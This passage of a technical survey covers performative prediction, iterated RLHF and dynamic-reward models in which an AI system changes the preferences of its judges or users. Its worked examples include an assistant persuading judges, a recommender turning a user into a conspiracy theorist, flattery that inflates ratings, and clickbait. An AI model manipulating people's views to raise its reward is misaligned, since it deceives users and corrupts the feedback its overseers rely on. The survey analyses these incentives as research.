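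In general, with drift δ per month, *n* ratings per month and noise variance σ², the best window is

w = (2σ² / nδ²)^(1/3)

Buying more ratings helps less when the target drifts than when it is fixed. A hundred times as many ratings would cut the error by a factor of ten for a fixed target, but only by about 4.6 for a drifting one, because the developer has to shorten the window to benefit from the extra data. The typical error at the best window is proportional to the cube root of δ. The same cube root appears in the regret per round, since *V*/*T* is the drift per round.

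The fastest long-run changes in the surveys are about 0.00125 a month on a scale from 0 to 1. At that pace, the best window for 100 yes-or-no ratings a month is over a year, so a developer does not need to react quickly. But both the formula and the regret guarantees assume that the judges drift independently of the assistant. In Wei and Luo's model, all *T* reward functions are fixed before the first round, so the learner cannot alter them.

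Dynamic regret would also be a misleading score if an assistant changed the judges' views. Suppose the assistant persuades everyone that parents may read their children's messages, and then always answers "you may". Its regret from then on is zero, because no other answer would earn more approval from the judges it has persuaded.

### When the system moves its own target

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of learning for "performative" predictions, which change what they predict. For example, if a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, default becomes more likely. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution, but in this framework the distribution *D*(θ) depends on the model's parameters θ, because people act on the model's predictions.

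This leaves two ways to say that a model is the best one. A performatively stable model has the lowest expected loss on the data that it produces itself:

θ_PS = argmin over θ of E[ loss(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce:

θ_PO = argmin over θ of E[ loss(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ)

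A deployed model is stable if, after people have reacted to it, no other model would fit them better as they now are. Testing whether it is optimal also requires asking how people would have reacted to the other models.

Developers can look for a stable point by retraining repeatedly. In each round, they collect data under the current model and fit a new model to that data. They have reached a stable point when the new model is the same as the old one.

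Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if the distribution is ε-sensitive, the loss is β-smooth and strongly convex with constant *c*, and ε < *c*/β. The distribution is ε-sensitive if two models that differ by a distance *d* produce distributions that differ by at most ε*d*. They measure the difference between distributions by the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The loss is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times any change in the data or the parameters. It is strongly convex with constant *c* if its upward curvature is at least *c* in every direction.

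The argument compares two models before and after one round of retraining. If the models start a distance *d* apart, their data differ by at most ε*d*, so the gradients of the expected losses differ by at most βε*d*. Strong convexity limits how far this can move the minimum, so the retrained models are at most (εβ/*c*)*d* apart. If εβ/*c* is less than 1, each round multiplies the distance between any two models by at most that factor, and the models must converge to a single point.

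### A permissive assistant and its judges

The following example can be solved by hand. A developer chooses how permissive an assistant is, *x*. The judges' ideal level of permissiveness, *z*, is 1 when *x* is 0 and rises by half as much as *x* does, so *z* = 1 + 0.5*x*. The loss is ½(*x* − *z*)² + ½*x*². The first term penalises disagreement with the judges, and the second penalises permissiveness itself, for reasons such as the harm that lenient advice sometimes does.

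When the developer retrains, it treats the judges' current ideal, *z*, as fixed data and minimizes the loss by setting *x* to *z*/2. Starting from *x* = 0, the judges' ideal is 1, so the developer sets *x* to 0.5. The ideal then rises to 1.25, and the next model has *x* = 0.625. The one after that has *x* = 0.656, and the sequence settles at 0.667. The theorem applies because ε is 0.5 and *c* and β are both 2. For these values, it guarantees that each round at least halves the distance to the stable point, and in this example each round cuts the distance to a quarter.

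Substituting 1 + 0.5*x* for *z* before minimising gives the performative optimum. The loss becomes ½(0.5*x* − 1)² + ½*x*², which is lowest at *x* = 0.4.

| Choice | Permissiveness *x* | Judges' ideal *z* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permissiveness | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.400 |
| Performatively stable | 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.444 |

Retraining ends up at a worse point because it doesn't account for the full effect of each step. Every increase in permissiveness also raises the judges' ideal, so the assistant has to become still more permissive to satisfy them, which adds to the loss. Perdomo and colleagues show that the gap between the two solutions is at most 2*L*ε/*c*, where *L* is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. In this example, the gap is 0.27, and the limit is 0.75 if *x* must lie between 0 and 1.

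If the judges respond much more strongly, retraining no longer converges. With *z* = 1 + 3*x*, it gives 0.5, 1.25 and 2.375 and keeps rising without limit. If the judges react against the assistant just as strongly, with *z* = 1 − 3*x*, it gives 0.5, −0.25 and 0.875, and the swings keep growing. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with no stable point, in which the right answer is 0 whenever the model's prediction is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

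They also show that weak influence alone is not enough. If the loss is linear, retraining can jump from one end of the permitted range to the other in every round, however small ε is. This is a problem for neural networks, whose losses are generally not strongly convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the framework so that the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. That assumption is more natural for an assistant, because its judges react to its answers and never see its weights.

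### Low loss and changed judges

Neither solution depends on whether it was good to move the judges' ideal away from 1. The performative optimum moves it less than the stable solution does, but only because satisfying a higher ideal incurs a larger penalty for permissiveness. If that penalty is removed, so that the loss is just ½(*x* − *z*)², retraining from zero gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, converging to 2. There the judges' ideal is also 2, twice its original value, and the loss is zero, so the solution is both stable and optimal.

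A performatively optimal forecast can even be false. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction, and their formulas also apply to a forecast of moral opinion that people read. Suppose that 70 per cent of a group would approve of a practice if the forecast were 50 per cent, and that approval rises by 2 points for every 10 points added to the forecast. The stable forecast is 75 per cent, and 75 per cent then approve. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 83 per cent, although only 77 per cent then approve. It overstates approval because the higher forecast makes the group more uniform, and individual opinions are easier to predict in a uniform group.

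The same logic appears in their treatment of strategic classification, where people change their details to get a better result from a known classifier. The performative optimum there is a Stackelberg equilibrium, the best move for a leader who can foresee how followers will react. An assistant's developer who pursues the performative optimum treats the judges as followers in this sense, and includes their reaction as one more quantity when minimising the loss.

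The framework of Perdomo and colleagues does not include the inaction baseline, the judges as they would have been without the system. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that they do not consider the case in which nobody deploys a model, so their framework cannot define the effect of deploying one. The paper also considers a predictor of what would happen without deployment, which does not minimise performative risk but, under certain conditions, is stable when the developer retrains it.

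In the permissiveness example, a developer who took the judges' original ideal of 1 as the target throughout would choose *x* = 0.5, which would still raise their ideal to 1.25. Measured against that new ideal, the loss is 0.406, barely above the optimum of 0.400 and below the 0.444 that retraining reaches. Ignoring the change in the ideal therefore adds very little loss here, although with other numbers it could add a great deal. When writing the objective, the developer has to choose which ideal the loss should refer to.

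### Policies that change rewards and transitions

Performative prediction deals with one prediction at a time. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends it to sequences of decisions. When a learner deploys a policy π, the environment becomes a Markov decision process (MDP) whose reward *r*_π and transition probabilities *P*_π both depend on π. A stable policy has the highest value of any policy in the MDP that it produces, while an optimal policy has the highest value when each policy runs in the MDP that it produces.

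This approach represents induced shift without putting the norms into the state. The states can remain ordinary conversations, so a learner does not have to visit billions of norm configurations. But the model assumes that the norms depend only on the policy now in use, not on how society arrived at them.

An example with one state and two actions shows that the solutions can differ. If the policy chooses action *a* with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for *a* and ½ + εθ for *b*. Whenever the policy uses *a* at all, *b* has the higher reward, so retraining eliminates *a* and the average reward is ½ per step. A policy that chooses *a* a quarter of the time averages ½ + ε/8. With ε = 0.2, the averages are 0.500 and 0.525. Mandal and colleagues don't interpret the example, but *b* could be a reassuring answer and *a* a harsh one. The assistant would then get more approval overall by being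 harsh with a quarter of its users than by reassuring everyone, because the harshness makes the others value reassurance more.

Convergence again requires the environment to respond weakly. It also requires a regularizer, a penalty term added to the reward. The penalty applies to the occupancy measure, which records how often, with discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. It grows as the policy concentrates on a few state-action pairs, so a heavy penalty stops the policy from changing sharply between rounds. Writing *S* for the number of states and ε_r and ε_p for the sensitivities of the reward and the transitions, Mandal and colleagues prove convergence if the weight λ of the penalty satisfies

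λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5S ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where γ is the discount factor. The condition is very demanding. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities at only 0.01, λ must be about two million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can collect more than 10 in total, while with two actions per state the penalty is at least 4.9 million for every policy. The theorem then guarantees that retraining converges to a policy that almost ignores the reward. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, so a much smaller penalty may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't promise that it will.

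Mandal and Radanović (2024) reduce the required penalty in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*. They assume that rewards and transitions are linear functions of a limited number of features, so their bounds depend on the number of features instead of the number of states. In the original setting, with some quantities treated as constants, their analysis lowers the penalty by a factor of *S*^(3/2)/(1 − γ)³, or roughly 30,000 for the ten-state case. They also bound the difference in value between the policy that retraining reaches and the performative optimum, and this bound shrinks to zero as the environment becomes less sensitive.

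### Judges who adjust slowly

People rarely change their moral views immediately after an AI system is updated. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models gradual change by making each round's environment depend on the previous environment as well as on the current policy. Its examples include chatbot users who adapt gradually.

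If the judges in the permissiveness example move only halfway towards their new ideal in each round, retraining gives 0.5, 0.563, 0.602 and 0.626, compared with 0.5, 0.625, 0.656 and 0.664 when they adjust at once. Both sequences approach 0.667. But a developer who measures the judges one round after raising *x* from 0 to 0.5 would find that their ideal has risen by only 0.125, half of the 0.25 it would eventually rise if the assistant stayed the same. Short trials of a new assistant can therefore underestimate its influence.

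Rank and colleagues compare three retraining schedules. Plain retraining updates the policy every round. Delayed retraining keeps each policy in place for several rounds so that the environment can settle. Their method, mixed delayed retraining, also waits but uses the samples from all the rounds. In their analysis, the two delayed methods need fewer retrainings and less data than plain retraining when the environment depends only weakly on the current policy, and the mixed version needs the fewest samples per round when the environment depends heavily on its own past. The mixed version also converged fastest in their simulations.

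The advice to wait conflicts with the advice for drift. A developer facing fast drift should use a short window and update often, while one facing slow induced shift should leave the assistant unchanged until its effect has fully appeared. The theorems do not show how to combine the two, because each set of results excludes one of the problems. The regret guarantees exclude any influence by the learner, and Perdomo and colleagues exclude drift by assuming that the same model always produces the same distribution, whenever a developer deploys it.

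### Finding the performative optimum

The methods above all aim for stability. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) present what they describe as the first algorithm to reach a performatively optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size and the required precision.

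Their algorithm estimates how a policy's value changes when both the policy and the environment's response to it change. It compares the values of slightly different policies, each in the environment that it produces, and then moves in the direction that raises the value. In the permissiveness example, a developer at the stable point of 0.667 could try 0.567 and 0.767 and let the judges settle each time. The losses would be 0.417 and 0.484, which shows that less permissiveness is better. At 0.4, trying 0.3 and 0.5 gives a loss of 0.406 both times, so the search stops.

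The guarantee holds when the regularizer dominates the environment's response, a condition similar to those for stable policies. Chen and Huang use a regularizer that favours policies that choose actions more randomly, and the policy they find is optimal for the reward with this term included. They also assume that the environment responds smoothly and that every policy visits every state often enough. The last assumption is hard to satisfy if some conversations arise only under unusual policies.

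When an assistant gives moral advice, searching for its optimal policy is a form of experiment on people. To compare two policies properly, the developer has to deploy each one until the judges' views have adjusted to it, then pick the one whose judges end up more satisfied. An efficient method for finding the optimum makes it more important to choose the right objective, because the method exploits the judges' reactions by design, and retraining doesn't.

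### Iterated RLHF

Standard RLHF trains a reward model once. In iterated RLHF, developers collect new comparisons of the latest model's answers, retrain the reward model, optimise the assistant against it and repeat. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, observe that this procedure fits the framework of performative prediction. The reward model is the predictor. Optimising the assistant against it changes the assistant's answers, and developers train the next reward model on comparisons of those new answers. A reward model is performatively stable if retraining it on comparisons of the answers it led to leaves it unchanged.

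They argue that the convergence theorem generally does not apply, because the sensitivity condition fails. A small change in the reward model can lead to a large change in the assistant optimised against it. If two answers have almost equal scores, a tiny adjustment can reverse their order, and the assistant switches from one to the other.

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which softens such switches. When optimisation runs to completion, raising one answer's score by *s* relative to another's multiplies the odds of choosing it by *e*^(*s*/*k*), where *k* is the weight of the penalty. With *k* = 0.1, a change of 0.01 in the relative score raises the odds by about 10 per cent. With the *k* of 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used in their experiments, the same change multiplies the odds by *e*^100. Real training stops well short of the theoretical optimum,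 so the assistant's behaviour is less extreme. The calculation suggests that a strong enough penalty could in principle restore the condition, much as the regularizer does in performative reinforcement learning. Wolf and colleagues also suggest that adjustments might bring the process closer to the theorem's conditions.

Their claim about sensitivity rests on a short theoretical argument, not a measurement. The argument removes a guarantee of fast convergence but doesn't show that iterated RLHF diverges, and their experiments are fairly reassuring about divergence. They ran four rounds with a small language model, using a much larger reward model in place of human labellers. The trained reward models came to match the larger model's preferences more closely, although the gains levelled off after the third round and the language model still exploited the reward model's errors to some extent.

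The set of answers to be judged changed from round to round, but the stand-in's preferences did not, so the experiments contain a performative loop but neither norm drift nor induced shift in the judges. Pooling the comparisons from every round so far was the best way to train each new reward model, and clearly beat using only the latest ones. This agrees with the window formula, in which δ is zero and the best window is unlimited when judges never change. But if judges drift, or the assistant has influenced them, the older comparisons record preferences that they may no longer hold. Pooling then makes the reward model slower to follow their current preferences, which is a fault if they have changed for their own reasons and may be an advantage if the assistant has talked them into it.

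## Formal models of whose judgement should count

When a judge's opinion changes, a developer has to decide which of her ratings to follow. A single reward model hides this decision because it treats ratings from different years as noisy readings of one opinion. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) introduces the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), which instead gives a person a separate reward function for each state of mind she can be in.

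A DR-MDP has the states *S* and actions *A* of an ordinary MDP, together with a set Θ of cognitive states. A cognitive state θ includes anything in the person's mind that affects how she rates an answer, such as her values, beliefs and mood. Each θ has its own reward function *R*_θ. The transition function

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the chance that answer *a*, in situation *s* and to a person in cognitive state θ, leads to situation *s′* and cognitive state θ′. Norm drift and induced shift are both movements in θ, but only induced shift depends on *a*. An interaction lasts for *H* steps, called the horizon, and the rewards add up without discounting.

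Informally, *R*_θ is the reward function that the best current reward-learning method would infer for the person in state θ. Such methods can't cleanly separate values from tiredness, hunger or false beliefs, so a change in any of these may appear as a new reward function. The model therefore covers much more than moral change.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total reward when *R*_θ scores every step. A cognitive state θ is reachable if it could occur under some policy. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every reachable θ.

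### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his natural outlook. His scores are as follows.

| Bob's outlook | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

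Each row also covers times when Bob has the other outlook. The natural Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he becomes a believer, and the believer wants to see them even if he stops believing. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

*Real-time reward* scores each step by Bob's outlook at that step. Over *H* steps, doing nothing scores 10*H*. Showing conspiracy theories throughout scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one. Doing nothing therefore scores higher over two steps (20 against 0), but showing conspiracy theories scores higher over three (100 against 30), and its lead grows by 90 with every further step.

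*Final reward* scores every step by Bob's outlook at the end, so a conspiracy theory scores higher than doing nothing even over a single step. After hearing the theory, Bob judges the step as a believer and gives it 100. If the system had done nothing, Bob would have kept his natural outlook and given the step 10.

*Initial reward* scores every step by the outlook Bob had at the start. The best policy is to leave him alone if he starts with his natural outlook, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it is to keep him one and to make him one again if he recovers. This is lock-in of one person's outlook. Collecting new ratings may not end it, because if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will again say that he wants conspiracy theories.

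### Why adding the judge's mind to the state settles nothing

An ordinary MDP can represent changing norms if the state includes them, and it can represent Bob if the state includes his outlook, θ. The reward for a step then has the form *R*(*s*, θ, *a*, *s′*, θ′), where θ is Bob's outlook before the step and θ′ is his outlook after it. When the system shows the natural Bob his first conspiracy theory, θ assigns the step a reward of −100 and θ′ assigns it 100. The theory of MDPs has no rule for choosing between them.

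Engineers would probably use the outlook before the step out of habit, which amounts to choosing real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues also prove that engineers aren't limited to this choice. For any rule that scores a complete interaction, storing the whole history in the state and giving the system the score at the end produces an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. Enlarging the state this way therefore works equally well no matter whose judgement counts.

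The scores alone may not be enough to decide whose judgement should count either. In a second example, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. Tired Diana gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge, while energised Diana gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge. The scores and transitions are the same as Bob's, yet many people would side with the natural Bob over the influenced one and with the energised Diana over the tired one. No formula that uses only the scores and transitions can match both judgements.

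One could object that the description omits relevant differences between the two cases, such as that conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that a developer could elicit every relevant fact as part of a reward. They are right about open-ended assistants, which can influence users in too many ways for anyone to list in advance. A narrow product such as a fitness app is easier, since its developer can decide once whether the energised user's judgement should prevail.

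### The case for real-time reward

A defender of real-time reward can argue that converting Bob makes his life better by his own scores, because the natural Bob dislikes one step and the influenced Bob enjoys all the rest. This assumes that scores from different outlooks share a scale and can meaningfully be added.

The natural and influenced Bobs could also exaggerate their scores to get their way. To prevent his conversion, the natural Bob would have to score it below −170 over three steps, or below −8,900 over a hundred. The influenced Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. Honest scores would avoid this escalation, but someone would still have to show that 100 from one Bob is worth as much as 100 from the other.

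Real-time reward is harder to defend in another of the paper's examples, where the person's original reward function gives 5 for inaction and 0 for influence, and the influenced one gives 25 and 20. The influence could be flattery that makes a judge add 20 points to everything. Both reward functions score inaction 5 points higher than influence at every step. But over three steps inaction earns 15, while two rounds of flattery followed by inaction earn 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time reward therefore selects conduct that the person opposes both before and after being influenced. A defender who thinks of the scores as happiness can accept this, since the flattered judge is happier, but it is a serious problem for one who thinks of them as approval, because nobody approved of the flattery.

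### Influence relative to inaction

To express the inaction baseline formally, Carroll and colleagues assume an inaction policy, π_noop, that always does nothing. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states under this policy. A policy π influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop)

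An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person in this sense. If even one optimal policy leaves the natural evolution unchanged, there is no influence incentive.

This definition includes side effects. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for acting at random, and random behaviour happens to unsettle people's views. The objective then creates an influence incentive, although the change in views doesn't raise the system's score. Tom Everitt and colleagues had earlier counted only cases in which control over the person's reward function would itself affect the system's score. The broader definition suits a developer who worries about outcomes more than motives. But it has no threshold, so even a tiny change in the probabilities counts as influence, and it doesn't distinguish manipulation from good teaching.

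### A poet who hates poetry

Under initial reward, a system can still gain by changing a person's values, even though its score always comes from the original ones. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he finds that he hates it.

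Under initial reward, the best policy is to push Derek into poetry and keep him there. This life scores highly by his original outlook but −10 a step by his new one. That figure could be −1,000 without changing the policy, because the objective never uses it. The system changes his outlook only as a means of reaching what he originally wanted most.

Derek's example refutes the claim that an assistant scored by a person's original values has no incentive to change them. One could still argue that Derek knew poetry might make him miserable and wanted it anyway, so an assistant that gave up at the first sign of misery would betray his ambition.

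### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives across several examples. In one, a news feed can offer ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait brings a higher reward from a trusting reader at first, but it leaves her disillusioned with the feed and lowers later rewards.

The table gives the best policy under each objective for Bob, Derek and the reader, where Bob starts with his natural outlook and the reader's interaction lasts at most two steps. Where several policies tie, the table lists the least desirable, as the paper does.

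| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | Convert him, from three steps | Leave him alone | Clickbait at the last step only |
| Final | The person's at the end | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step | News |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
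| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, with influence forbidden | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Privileged | Those of one chosen outlook | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Those of every reachable outlook | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

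Real-time reward is closest to reinforcement learning in recommender systems, where each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. A developer would be using much the same objective if they collected a thumbs up or down after every reply and trained an assistant to maximise the total score over a conversation.

Final reward resembles RLHF, because RLHF judges compare answers after reading them. Flattery, an authoritative tone or a hidden fact can therefore improve their verdict. Final reward also produces the strangest policy in the table, in which the assistant encourages Derek at every step except the last. Stopping at that point apparently makes Derek ambitious again, so he approves of the life he led while unhappy.

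The comparison with RLHF treats each token, or fragment of a word, as a step, so an answer changes the person judging it as it is generated. Carroll and colleagues admit that this stretches the idea of preference change. If a step is a whole reply, RLHF looks myopic instead, because developers usually optimise one reply at a time. The weaknesses one expects from RLHF therefore depend partly on what counts as a step.

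A developer uses something like initial reward when it first learns a reward model and then trains an assistant against it over long simulated conversations. In the paper's example, a therapy chatbot is trained on the current preferences of a user, Charlie. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at that time, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

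Natural-shifts reward is designed to avoid this kind of lock-in by scoring each step according to the outlook the person would probably have had by then without the system. Carroll and others used a similar objective in earlier work on simulated recommender systems. Natural-shifts reward lets Charlie change his mind at his own pace, but gives the chatbot no credit for helping him do better than that. It also doesn't protect Derek, who would have remained ambitious without the assistant, so each step is still scored according to his ambitious outlook.

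The paper introduces constrained real-time reward, which allows only policies that let people's reward functions change exactly as they would have without the system. This rules out influence by definition, but it also makes the system much less useful. In most of the paper's examples, only inaction is optimal under this constraint, and a tutor subject to it could not teach anything that changed what a pupil cared about.

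Privileged reward relies on someone to choose the correct outlook. Examples include methods that try to remove cognitive biases from people's ratings, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which would aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The objective is fine if the choice is right, but the other objectives were meant to avoid the problem of making that choice. Influence also remains possible, since someone might choose Derek's ambitious outlook.

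### Long and short horizons

Real-time reward favours converting Bob only when the horizon is three or longer, so a shorter horizon might seem to be the remedy. The paper's main theorem concerns long horizons in finite, deterministic problems with two reward functions, where the system can move the person from the first to the second but never back. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than any policy can earn without it, then for a long enough horizon, every policy that is optimal under real-time reward makes the change.

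The proof works because bringing about the change takes a fixed number of steps and so can lose only a fixed amount of reward, while the advantage afterwards accumulates for as long as the interaction lasts. Bob strictly falls outside the theorem because he recovers when the system stops, but the arithmetic is the same. If the influenced Bob assigned conspiracy theories a reward of only 11 per step, one more than the natural Bob assigns to being left alone, converting him would still yield more total reward over any horizon of 112 steps or more.

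Discounting weakens the result. If the interaction never ends and later rewards count for less, converting Bob increases total reward when the discount factor is above 0.55 with the original score of 100, but only above 0.991 with a score of 11. Discounting can remove the incentive for influence whose benefits come slowly, but it has to be very steep to do so when the benefits come at once.

The clickbait example shows that short horizons have their own danger. A feed optimized only one step ahead serves clickbait, because the click counts towards its reward and the later effects of lost trust don't. With a two-step horizon, it serves news first and clickbait second, when there is no later reward to lose. If it makes a new two-step plan at every step, it only ever carries out the first step of each plan, so it serves only news. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one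 of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

A longer horizon may bring in other kinds of influence, including some that take too many steps for a system with a short horizon to discover in training. A recommender with a horizon long enough to stop it serving clickbait might also benefit from creating addictive habits. In one constructed example, influence gives a reward of -10 a step for two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero, while inaction gives 1 a step. Influence is the better policy only for horizons from 6 to 15. A developer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive to influence and could wrongly conclude that there was none in between.

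It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimises. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by its predicted effect on how long the user would keep watching in that session. The recommender made one choice at a time, but the prediction included the effects of what the user and the recommender would do next. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate, repeated retraining on such a measure leads towards the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. A developer who limits the horizon therefore has to check both what the reward measures and how many steps ahead the algorithm plans.

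### Influence that every self endorses

Since no horizon is safe, the paper proposes an objective that permits influence only if every reachable outlook accepts it. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total that *R*_θ assigns to the policy π. Of the policies that pass, the developer picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one outlook and at least as good for all the rest. Hence the name ParetoUD. It generalises a test for nudges by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who asks whether people approve of the nudge both before and after it.

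The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The would-be cook and the would-be teacher disagree about which career is best, but they and the undecided Taylor all think that staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career. The rule doesn't need a common scale for the three outlooks, because it only compares each outlook's score for a policy with that same outlook's score for inaction.

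The rule permits only inaction for Bob. Each time the system shows him a conspiracy theory, the total score by his natural outlook falls by 110, and nothing can make up for this because that outlook never gives more than 10. For the same reason, Diana's trainer may never nudge her. The rule allows inaction without anyone's consent, even though the influenced Bob and the energised Diana score it at −100. It ensures that no outlook scores the outcome lower than inaction, however low that outlook scores inaction.

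It might treat moral advice in a similar way. Suppose the mother who asks about her son's messages could come to hold a strict or a permissive view. With the strict view, she would score "you may not" at 1 and "you may" at −1, and with the permissive view she would do the reverse. With either view, she would score silence at 0 and "it depends on what you fear" at 0.5. If the assistant has to pick one answer, both plain verdicts fail, because each would leave her worse off than silence would under one of the views. "It depends" passes, but if she thought that answer worse than silence under either view, only silence would pass.

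The set of people who can object also grows with the system's power. A policy must be acceptable from every outlook a user could reach, including outlooks that nobody would hold unless the system produced them. If an assistant is persuasive enough to turn a user into a fanatic, its policy must satisfy the fanatic as well, even if the assistant never creates one. A more persuasive assistant therefore tends to have fewer permissible actions. This caution is reasonable, but it makes the rule least useful for the assistants that could help people most. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if the rule permits only inaction, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

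### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reject inaction as a goal. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself, and want developers to control the path that preferences take. They criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend inaction, and they say this happens because inaction leaves the reward function unchanged. That explanation is mistaken, since people in a DR-MDP can change even when the system does nothing. Inaction always passes because ParetoUD compares each policy with inaction, and inaction is exactly as good as itself. They are still right that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, which is a practical problem.

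Their model divides preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. It also separates a person's preferences from her beliefs, and the system's action from the design of the interaction. In the mother's case, the action is the app's answer, and the design includes whether the app offers her two buttons or a text box. The system maximises an estimate of her well-being over the whole path, subject to five conditions.

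*Inner coherence* limits conflict between the layers. *D* measures how far the layers' recommended choices differ at each step, and its discounted sum over the path must not exceed a tolerance. A person who works such long hours to support her family that she hardly sees them would score badly.

*Reflective endorsement* limits how much the person regrets the path when she looks back from its end. It is similar to final reward and has the same main weakness, which is that the path may have changed the person who judges it. If Bob has become a contented conspiracy theorist, the path that led him there passes the test because he doesn't regret it.

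*Bounded influence* compares the person's preferences with those she would have had under a baseline policy π₀. The distance between the two at time *t* is

Δ(t) = d( E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀] )

This distance must never exceed a maximum at any step, and its sum over all steps must stay within a budget *B*.

The formula has two consequences that the paper doesn't discuss. First, because it adds up the distance at every step, a lasting change keeps using the budget. A shift of 0.1 that lasts a hundred steps uses as much of it as a shift of 1 that lasts ten. Over a long enough period, a fixed budget therefore rules out any permanent influence, and the system ends up close to the inaction that Kanwal and Tran wanted to avoid. Second, the formula compares averages. If a system moves a user to one extreme or the other with equal probability, her average position stays in the middle and the measured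 influence is zero. The definition in Carroll and colleagues would detect this influence because it compares whole distributions.

*Epistemic integrity* requires that the expected error in the beliefs behind a person's preferences not increase. It applies to factual errors, not moral disagreement. An assistant would violate it by falsely telling users that most people now accept a practice, but not by telling them so truthfully, even if the news led more people to accept it.

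*Empowerment under uncertainty* requires the system to preserve a person's future options when it is unsure what she wants. Kanwal and Tran describe this condition in words but do not express it as an inequality.

The conditions protect Bob better than they protect someone whose moral views the system might change. Conspiracy theories are false, so epistemic integrity could stop the system from spreading them. If an assistant persuaded a user to change her mind about euthanasia without misstating any fact, epistemic integrity would not apply, and she might well endorse the change afterwards. Unless the change put her in conflict with herself or closed off her options, only the limit on influence would still protect her, so her protection would depend heavily on the size of *B* and the choice of π₀.

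Kanwal and Tran leave both open, along with the tolerances and the ways of measuring each quantity. They say that designers and institutions determine the design of the interaction, but they don't say who should set the limits. By default the choice would fall to the developer, who may earn more from users whom the product has changed. The paper is a workshop sketch with no algorithm or experiment, and it contributes a list of the decisions that someone would have to make. It also proposes that requirements grow stricter as a system's influence grows, which is sensible but requires a way to measure that influence.

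### From one user to a population

Most of these examples concern one person, but norms belong to groups. Carroll and colleagues think the DR-MDP could easily be adapted by letting θ stand for a society's combined preferences. The notation carries over, but several of the arguments change.

The early and late Bob are the same man, so each has some claim to speak for the other, but a population comes to consist of different people. Over sixty years, initial reward would leave decisions to people who have mostly died, and final reward to people who were mostly too young to be asked at the start. Natural-shifts reward looks better here than it does for one person, because it lets new generations replace the old at their natural pace. ParetoUD looks worse, because any reachable configuration of a society's norms could rule out a policy, and even thirty practices allow over a billion configurations.

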